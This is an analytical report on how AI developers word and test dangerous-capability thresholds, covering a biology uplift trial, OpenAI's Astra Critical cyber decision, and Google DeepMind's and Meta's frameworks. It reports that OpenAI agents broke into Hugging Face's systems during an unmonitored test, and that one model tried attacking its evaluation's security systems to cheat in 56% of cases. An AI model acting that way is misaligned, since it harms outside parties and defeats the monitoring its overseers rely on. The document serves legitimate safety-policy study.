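| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had kept up their attendance. The model arm also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the model had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

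The model arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the true effect is above 1. The same method gave 1.32 for the core sequence, because it drew on the better results from the other tasks. The 1.4 figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis would.

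A threshold should also specify whether it applies to a single task or to a whole project. If a project needed three tasks and a model independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of finishing the project by about 2.7. The trial's estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence shows no sign of this compounding.

The people who ran the trial have emphasised different parts of the result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it a positive trend that was not statistically significant. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), reported that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the trial is very weak evidence against a small effect but strong evidence against one as large as forecasters had expected, with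 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the model arm finishing.

### How many people a trial needs

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. The tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rate they saw in the internet arm, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

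If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it, each arm needs roughly this many people:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the common conventions that a trial should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the model has no effect, and detect a real effect of the chosen size 80% of the time (its power). For a doubling from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 430 people per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. A fivefold rise, from 5% to 25%, needs only about 50 per arm, because the difference between the arms is four times as large and the formula divides by its square.

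A safety framework often needs the opposite result, evidence that a model is below the threshold. That usually takes even more people. The last column of the table estimates how many people a trial would need to have an 80% chance of the whole 95% interval falling below the threshold, if the model gave no help.

| Uplift written into the threshold | Success rate, from a 5% baseline | People per arm to detect it | People per arm to rule it out |
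|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 7% | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| 2 times | 10% | 435 | 620 |
| 3 times | 15% | 140 | 250 |
| 5 times | 25% | 50 | 115 |

(Hong and colleagues excluded a fivefold uplift with fewer people than this partly because the model arm happened to do slightly worse than the internet arm.)

Whether a trial can test a threshold therefore depends on the size of the effect the threshold specifies. METR mentions 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. Detecting a rise of that size from a 5% baseline, to 20%, takes about 75 people per arm, almost exactly the size of this trial. Detecting a doubling to 10% would take 870 people in total. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, so one with 870 participants would cost nearly $11 million if the cost rose in proportion. It would probably rise more slowly, since METR describes most of the costs as fixed,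 but the trial would still need laboratory space for 870 novices.

A fivefold threshold is easier to test, but choosing it for that reason alone would be a mistake, because it is too high if a doubling is dangerous. It may be better to give people more time or an easier task, so that more of them succeed without the model. If 20% of the internet arm succeeded, a trial could detect a doubling with about 80 people per arm. However, an easier task is less like making a weapon.

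### How far the result applies

The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. Developers released four frontier models while it ran, according to METR, and a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. No company could wait for a trial like this before each release. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already strengthened their safeguards as a precaution in 2025. A numerical threshold would not have changed those decisions, because the results of the trial that might have tested it were not yet available.

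Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest substitute is a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* analyses participants' conversations with the models in the earlier trial and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of assembling them, while a 2026 model gets both right. It is therefore risky to assume that the 2025 result still holds, although a novice may not be able to carry out even correct advice.

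The tasks were also easier than an attacker's work in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, connect the tasks or do the cloning at its full difficulty. But they worked alone for at most 156 hours, while Anthropic's 2025 threshold allowed an attacker funding and up to a year. Any estimate of the real chance of an attack would have to adjust for these differences. Their effect on the risk ratio is even harder to guess, because extra time might help the internet arm catch up or might help the model arm get more from the models.

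The result of an uplift study also depends on the user as well as the model. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model find the problem. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people are likely to get better at using these tools. But more practice might not be enough, since heavier use within the model arm did not predict success at cell culture, and participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

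Trials with experts would be harder still. METR expects expert teams to be harder to recruit than novices, and success to be harder to define when the work is new. Using teams also reduces the sample size, because each team counts as one result. RAND's 45 participants produced only 15 results. Testing even a fivefold threshold, from a 5% baseline, would need about 50 teams per arm, or 300 experts in total with teams of three. A trial of this kind is therefore probably impractical for Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons, which concerns expert teams with recent PhDs from top programmes.

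### Whether cheaper tests can take the place of trials

All this makes proxy measures attractive. A company can give a model a set of questions within hours of finishing it and repeat the test on every new version, without teaching hundreds of people skills they could misuse. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* found early signs that software could grade models' laboratory instructions about as well as human experts, which would reduce the need for slow and costly studies with people, though it called for a more rigorous check of the software's accuracy. Proxy measures may save less money once the cost of building the tests is included. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and notes that models tend to outscore experts on a new benchmark within months, after which companies can no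 longer use it to show that a model is safe.

The main objection is that nobody has shown these scores predict success in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the study had 57 novices and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, all of which were available in the laboratory trial. That paper also lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial of written acquisition plans.

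The laboratory estimate of 1.4 is far lower than the 4.16 found on computer tasks, even though the models were similar. The two ratios need not agree, because the first measures success at physical tasks and the second measures accuracy on questions. But a company with a threshold of "three times" could have put the same models above it using the computer tasks and below it using the laboratory trial.

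Scores for models working alone are an even worse measure of what a novice can do with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, Hindustan Times reports averages of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with language models and 55–61% for the latest models alone. The models tested alone may have scored higher partly because they were newer, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often beat the novices who were using them. Hindustan Times says that results like these influenced companies' recent decisions to add safeguards. Such results are a fair reason for caution, because they suggest how much a more skilful user might get out of the model, but they are poor evidence of how much a novice already gets.

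The conversations that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed give some reason to hope for better proxies. If wrong advice was a large part of why novices failed, a test that measured the right kind of advice could help predict whether they would succeed, though it would be of little use if they mainly lacked practical skill. The results in cloning fit the explanation that wrong advice was a large part of the problem. The models often produced incorrect sequences, and participants who used the models ordered materials sooner but were no quicker to order the correct ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

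Some newer tests are closer to this kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw data from routine experiments, including failed ones and ambiguous images. These seem more realistic than questions based on the tidy figures in published papers, but they still test the model without a novice working in the lab.

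METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean, with companies relying on the benchmarks for models released in between. This only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. The proposal also requires several trials with models of different ability, because one trial can't show how laboratory success changes as benchmark scores rise.

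## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Anthropic's biological thresholds describe the help a model gives a person. OpenAI uses similar wording for biology, but its cybersecurity levels describe what a model can do by itself, which a company can test without recruiting volunteers. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher of the two cybersecurity levels.

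### The definitions of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, from December 2023, used the same dollar figure but referred only to harm to "many individuals". The 2025 definition is clearer about severity but still gives no probability, which a risk threshold also needs.

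The framework has High and Critical levels for three kinds of ability. When OpenAI announced the new version, it explained that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open new routes.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat from start to finish through connected tools, without human intervention |
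| Cybersecurity | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
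| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at High needs strong security while OpenAI develops it. For biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. For all three abilities, the framework says OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

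The biology wording for High has a clear baseline because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, which came before ChatGPT. It also describes the attacker as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. But "enables" could mean either that novices who had no chance of success now have one, or that more novices succeed than before. A few novices in the 2025 laboratory trial succeeded without a model, so OpenAI would need to say how large a rise in the success rate counts as High.

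The cybersecurity wording has other gaps. A "reasonably hardened" target might be a company that installs its software updates on time, or one whose security staff monitor its network around the clock. "Many" systems could mean three or thirty. A "critical" system might be the controls of a power station or a popular web browser. Neither level's definition specifies how often the model has to succeed.

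In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High more concretely, as the ability to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. This description puts High very close to the first half of Critical. The two differ mainly in how many systems the model can break, how important those systems are, and how much human help it needs.

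The Critical level for self-improvement is the most quantitative. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024. However, the faster pace has to last several months, so OpenAI could confirm it only after building several more generations. The framework calls this a lagging indicator. The leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", would give an earlier warning but has no numerical threshold.

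### What a model can do and how much it helps

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies both of OpenAI's cybersecurity levels as capability-based and points out that neither specifies a counterfactual, meaning what attackers could do without the model. A tester can check a capability threshold by giving the model tools and a target, without a comparison group. One convincing success shows that the model has the ability at least some of the time.

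Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Better tools or prompts might also raise the rate. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and regards any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

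Testing a threshold based on uplift requires trials with people. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its "deep dives", the slower investigations it can order when it needs more evidence. Its routine biology tests measure uplift only by proxy. They check whether the model can provide sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and whether it can use tools such as those for ordering materials.

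Each kind of wording can miss something important. Suppose an attack has ten steps that each take a hacker an hour, and a model automates nine of them. The hacker can now carry out ten times as many attacks, which is a great deal of uplift, but the model would fail a test that required it to work without human intervention. Conversely, a model might pass the capability test by automating an attack that criminals can already carry out just as cheaply with existing software, which would add very little risk.

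OpenAI partly deals with this elsewhere in the framework. It tracks an ability only if people could not cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021. It may also adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

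### How OpenAI decides which level applies

Every model covered by the framework first goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a level. OpenAI compiles the results into a report for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

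OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. It appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can act without the SAG. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI therefore sets scores beforehand, but the framework doesn't publish them, and a model that reaches one is not automatically High or Critical. The decision also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI explains that the automated tests measure proxies and may be flawed, so somebody has to consider how reliable the results are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, adds that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. A high score on these rule-out evaluations only shows that OpenAI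 needs to look further.

### The first two High decisions

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and other tools, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. Both decisions were precautionary. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

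OpenAI had prepared for both decisions. In June 2025 it described the extra safeguards, testing and security it was adding as its models approached High in biology. In its post on cyber resilience, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A more exact definition of High probably wouldn't have changed either decision unless it had come with a test good enough to show that a model was below High.

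The High label affected release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February 2026. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to look for misuse, and later investigating suspicious accounts.

The label did less to protect OpenAI's own testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework's High safeguards apply mainly to release and large-scale internal use, and OpenAI had not extended its monitoring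 to every test and training run that used tools.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but named no test and gave no score. It then tightened security, paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent.

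This was a weaker precaution than OpenAI had used at High. If OpenAI had treated the doubtful case as Critical, its framework would have called for a halt to development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Instead, OpenAI let some work continue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

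There is a reasonable defence of this. The framework only requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross the threshold, not to treat every doubtful model as past it. A complete halt could also have delayed safety research, which OpenAI moved to the more secure systems first. But this approach made the difference between "cannot rule out" and "has reached" matter much more at Critical than it had at High.

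The effects of the Astra finding and the Hugging Face incident are hard to separate because OpenAI cited both as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, it paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The clearest effect of the Astra finding alone is that OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It had previously required monitoring only for training and tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

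On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* describes four main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | How well it fits the Critical wording |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws | 100% | Poorly: the flaws were known, and Astra may have seen some of the answers in training |
| 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Ran its own code far more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days | Partly: it found unknown flaws, but in only one piece of software |
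| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | Escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer | Well, though OpenAI does not specify how much the experts helped |
| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control | Well, with the same uncertainty about the experts' help |

The expert-led tests are stronger evidence than most of what companies use to judge whether a model has reached a biological threshold. They show the model doing something very close to what the threshold describes, so evaluators don't have to guess how a quiz score relates to a real attack.

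OpenAI still had to interpret the wording. It did not specify which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, but the evidence mostly concerns the first, which is about finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, although each may run on a huge number of computers. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than "without human intervention". *Path to Astra* does not state what score would have made a model Critical, so readers can't tell how far past the threshold Astra is or what result would have kept it at High.

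If the framework had required working exploits in ten separate systems, OpenAI would have needed more tests before it could call Astra Critical. But it had already introduced most of the stricter controls on 7 August, so the sharper definition might have delayed the label without much effect on how OpenAI handled the model.

### Safeguards for a Critical model

A larger gap was that the 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but two weeks later it applied the Critical label under the old text.

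OpenAI then decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's general test for releasing a model. In one evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

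These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say what results would have been good enough. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the forbidden requests. The classifiers and account checks may have caught many of those, but the refusal figure doesn't measure their effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, had already called the safeguard standard for High "super vague" because it was unclear how much assurance would suffice. This objection is stronger for Critical, because OpenAI hadn't even published examples for that level.

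The label did restrict what users could do. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered higher-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

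### The case for and against holistic judgement

The main criticism of this system is that the SAG and OpenAI's leadership decide a model's level by judgement, and no test result settles the question. They work for a company that loses time and sales when a model reaches a higher level. Anterola and colleagues object that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that commitments across the industry were so vague that readers could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises.

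Who prepares the evidence is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026, shortly before the Astra decisions, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

Astra's results support OpenAI's case for using judgement. If a score above 90% on ExploitBench automatically made a model Critical, the label would have relied on a test of known flaws, whose answers the model might have memorised. OpenAI noticed this problem and built a newer test. A fixed score could also miss a dangerous model that did badly because testers used poor tools. So far, OpenAI has used its judgement to give models the higher label when the evidence was uncertain or incomplete.

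This justifies using judgement to decide how far to trust a result, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI keeps the indicative thresholds out of the framework. OpenAI could publish them, let the SAG overrule them, and explain each exception. Some of the tests might have to stay secret to prevent cheating or misuse, but OpenAI could still publish the threshold scores without the questions.

### The revision OpenAI promised

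OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, which include written safety arguments for training runs.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes some of those practices. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release, and OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time for safety work. According to the post, OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The 2025 framework is stricter and requires the SAG to review the reports for every release the framework covers.

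There is no revised text to compare, so the best guide to how the wording has changed is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document calls its levels tiers. For biology and cybersecurity, Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. Tier 2 repeats the High wording, but for cybersecurity it adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The addition identifies who benefits, which the original did not, but "substantial" is another word of degree without a number or a baseline.

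The definition of harm changed much more. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The new financial limit is more than a hundred times lower, yet the abilities that put a model in Tier 2 or Tier 3 are nearly the same as before. If OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from a limit on harm, this change should have moved them. It probably chose the abilities first and applied the legal definition of harm afterwards.

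OpenAI has since proposed much more numerical thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of capability limits, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

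Two people using the same text and software would calculate the same perplexity, but they could disagree about what counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems". However, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is also a very indirect measure of danger, since it doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour, and they would need separate evidence to work out which perplexity score matches that point.

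## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: three other ways to word a threshold

Perplexity limits would be exact but only loosely connected to danger. Three other developers balance exactness and relevance differently. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the extra harm a model would cause. Meta describes particular attacks and considers how much a model would contribute to them. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set limits on test scores in 2025. All three companies revised their frameworks in 2026, when Meta replaced its main standard and xAI deleted its numerical limits.

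### Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons omits "sufficient" and specifies attackers with low to medium resources.

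The cyber sentence has no baseline, and Jackson and colleagues criticized the previous version for the same omission. But a footnote to the weapons threshold makes a world without generative AI the baseline for all the misuse thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found the same baseline in the previous version. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, it stays fixed as models improve but is hard to recreate in an experiment.

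"Sufficient" is also less vague than it looks, because uplift is sufficient when it leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm of each success. But "additional expected harm at severe scale" has two possible meanings. Suppose a severe attack would kill 10,000 people and a model raises its yearly chance from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. On average, the model adds one death per year. The model is far below the threshold if the added expected harm itself has to be severe, but has crossed it if any added risk of a severe attack counts.

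Google DeepMind doesn't specify which meaning it intends, or how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe. The April 2026 revision made this omission more important by adding a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". A company can't reliably sort models into those two groups without knowing where significant harm becomes severe.

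Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm, whereas OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This might happen if the model could automate attacks on well-defended companies but those companies could repair the damage cheaply.

An outside tester could run an uplift study on one of Google's Gemini models but couldn't tell whether the model had reached the threshold, because Google DeepMind's framework doesn't include its reference scenarios or its definition of severe harm.

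It doesn't give the alert thresholds either. Google DeepMind sets these slightly below each Critical Capability Level, to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the level itself and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be easier than the real task. But if outsiders can't see the old and new figures, they can't tell whether the company has corrected a bad test or relaxed its standard.

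Before a release, an "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the revision an improvement but calls its governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Outsiders can examine how much security the thresholds call for. In April, Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for models that reach its misuse thresholds to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind acknowledged that states might want to steal such a model, but judged that the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation, because defenders could automate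 their own work and society could adapt. It gave no figures for the benefits or the harm. A numerical definition of "severe" would not have settled this decision, which depends mostly on how quickly defences would improve after a theft.

### Meta's move away from "uniquely enable"

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which describes how someone could cause a particular catastrophe. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* made "substantially contribute to" the main standard instead. By Meta's definitions, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor".

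| | 2025 framework | April 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | "Uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute to" |
| Target in the corporate break-in scenario | A fully patched network with state-of-the-art security | A network with security typical of its kind |
| Cost comparison in that scenario | Black-market services | What is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
| Response at High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
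| Response at Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |

The new standard is easier to meet, because a model that makes an attack much cheaper can meet it even if the attackers had another way to carry it out. But the consequences are milder, since Meta may now release a High model, or keep developing a Critical one, if it can show that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Part of the Critical definition still uses the old phrase, and also covers a model whose release could uniquely enable a threat scenario if Meta can't mitigate the risk.

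"A material factor" is another phrase of degree, but Meta makes it more concrete with example tests. For cyberattacks, the first stage is a set of simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. If the model scores below 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as High and doesn't deploy it before finishing harder tests. Meta would confirm the High rating if, for example, the model broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms.

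The 75% threshold is easier to reach than it seems because the model gets ten tries at each challenge. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model that fails nearly seven times out of eight can therefore trigger further testing. This makes the test a reasonable rule-out evaluation, and the rule also covers what happens while the answer is uncertain.

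Outsiders could run the simple tests, since Meta's examples include challenges from past competitions and from Cybench, a published set of 40. But they would usually have only the released model, while Meta tests versions without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. Their judgement still matters in biology, where Meta has not published the capability score at which a model is rated High.

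Muse Spark was the first prominent release under the new framework. On 8 April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework and a safety report on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark had refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. The framework's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a test of refusals, is at least 80% refusals or safe answers in ordinary use and 40% under typical attempts to get round the safeguards. If the two tests are comparable, Muse Spark easily met the ordinary-use figure.

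This result is decent evidence that the safeguards worked on that benchmark, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without them. Meta had almost certainly finished most of its testing before it published the limits, so readers also can't tell whether it set the limits before or after testing. A sharper definition of "substantially" probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because Meta can release even a model rated High if it considers the safeguards good enough.

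### How a moving baseline can hide a growing risk

To decide whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, a company has to compare it with everything else the attacker could use, including other AI models. As those models improve, a new one has to give the attacker more help to meet the threshold, which can produce the "boiling frog" effect that Ziosi and colleagues warned about. Measuring risk by comparison with competitors has the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies do this and warned that it could weaken standards across the industry.

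Suppose that companies A and B take turns releasing models, and both consider a 25% rise in successful attacks substantial. Without generative AI, there would be 100 successful attacks per year. All the figures are invented.

| Release | Successful attacks per year | Increase over the situation just before release | Increase over a world without generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (company A) | 120 | 20% | 20% |
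| 2 (company B) | 140 | 17% | 40% |
| 3 (company A) | 165 | 18% | 65% |
| 4 (company B) | 195 | 18% | 95% |

No release raises the number of attacks by 25% over the level just before it. With the fixed baseline, the second release and every later one cross the threshold. If company A instead compared the level after release 3 with the level after its own first model, it would find a rise of about 38%, although company B caused nearly half of it.

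A threshold that uses the word "uniquely" can also miss a sudden jump. Suppose both companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would raise attacks from 100 to 195. Withdrawing one model would not reduce attacks, because attackers could use the other. Each company could therefore truthfully claim that its model did not uniquely enable the extra 95 attacks, even though none of them would have happened if neither model had been released.

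Meta's revision only partly fixes this. The 2025 cyber scenarios compared the cost of an attack with black-market prices, which could fall as criminals adopted AI. The new ones compare it with what is feasible without "Frontier AI", which Meta defines as a new or substantially modified model that it is developing for deployment. Read literally, this baseline still includes Meta's older models and its competitors' models, so it can change too. Meta's definition of an uplift study also gives the comparison group "existing AI models". In the invented example, such a study would measure an 18% effect for release 4, when the total increase is 95%.

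Companies can fairly reply to this criticism that withholding something attackers can already get prevents little harm. If company B held back release 4, it would prevent 30 attacks per year, not 95, because attackers would still have release 3. If release 4 were no more capable than release 3, withholding it might prevent almost no attacks, and strict safeguards would mainly inconvenience legitimate users.

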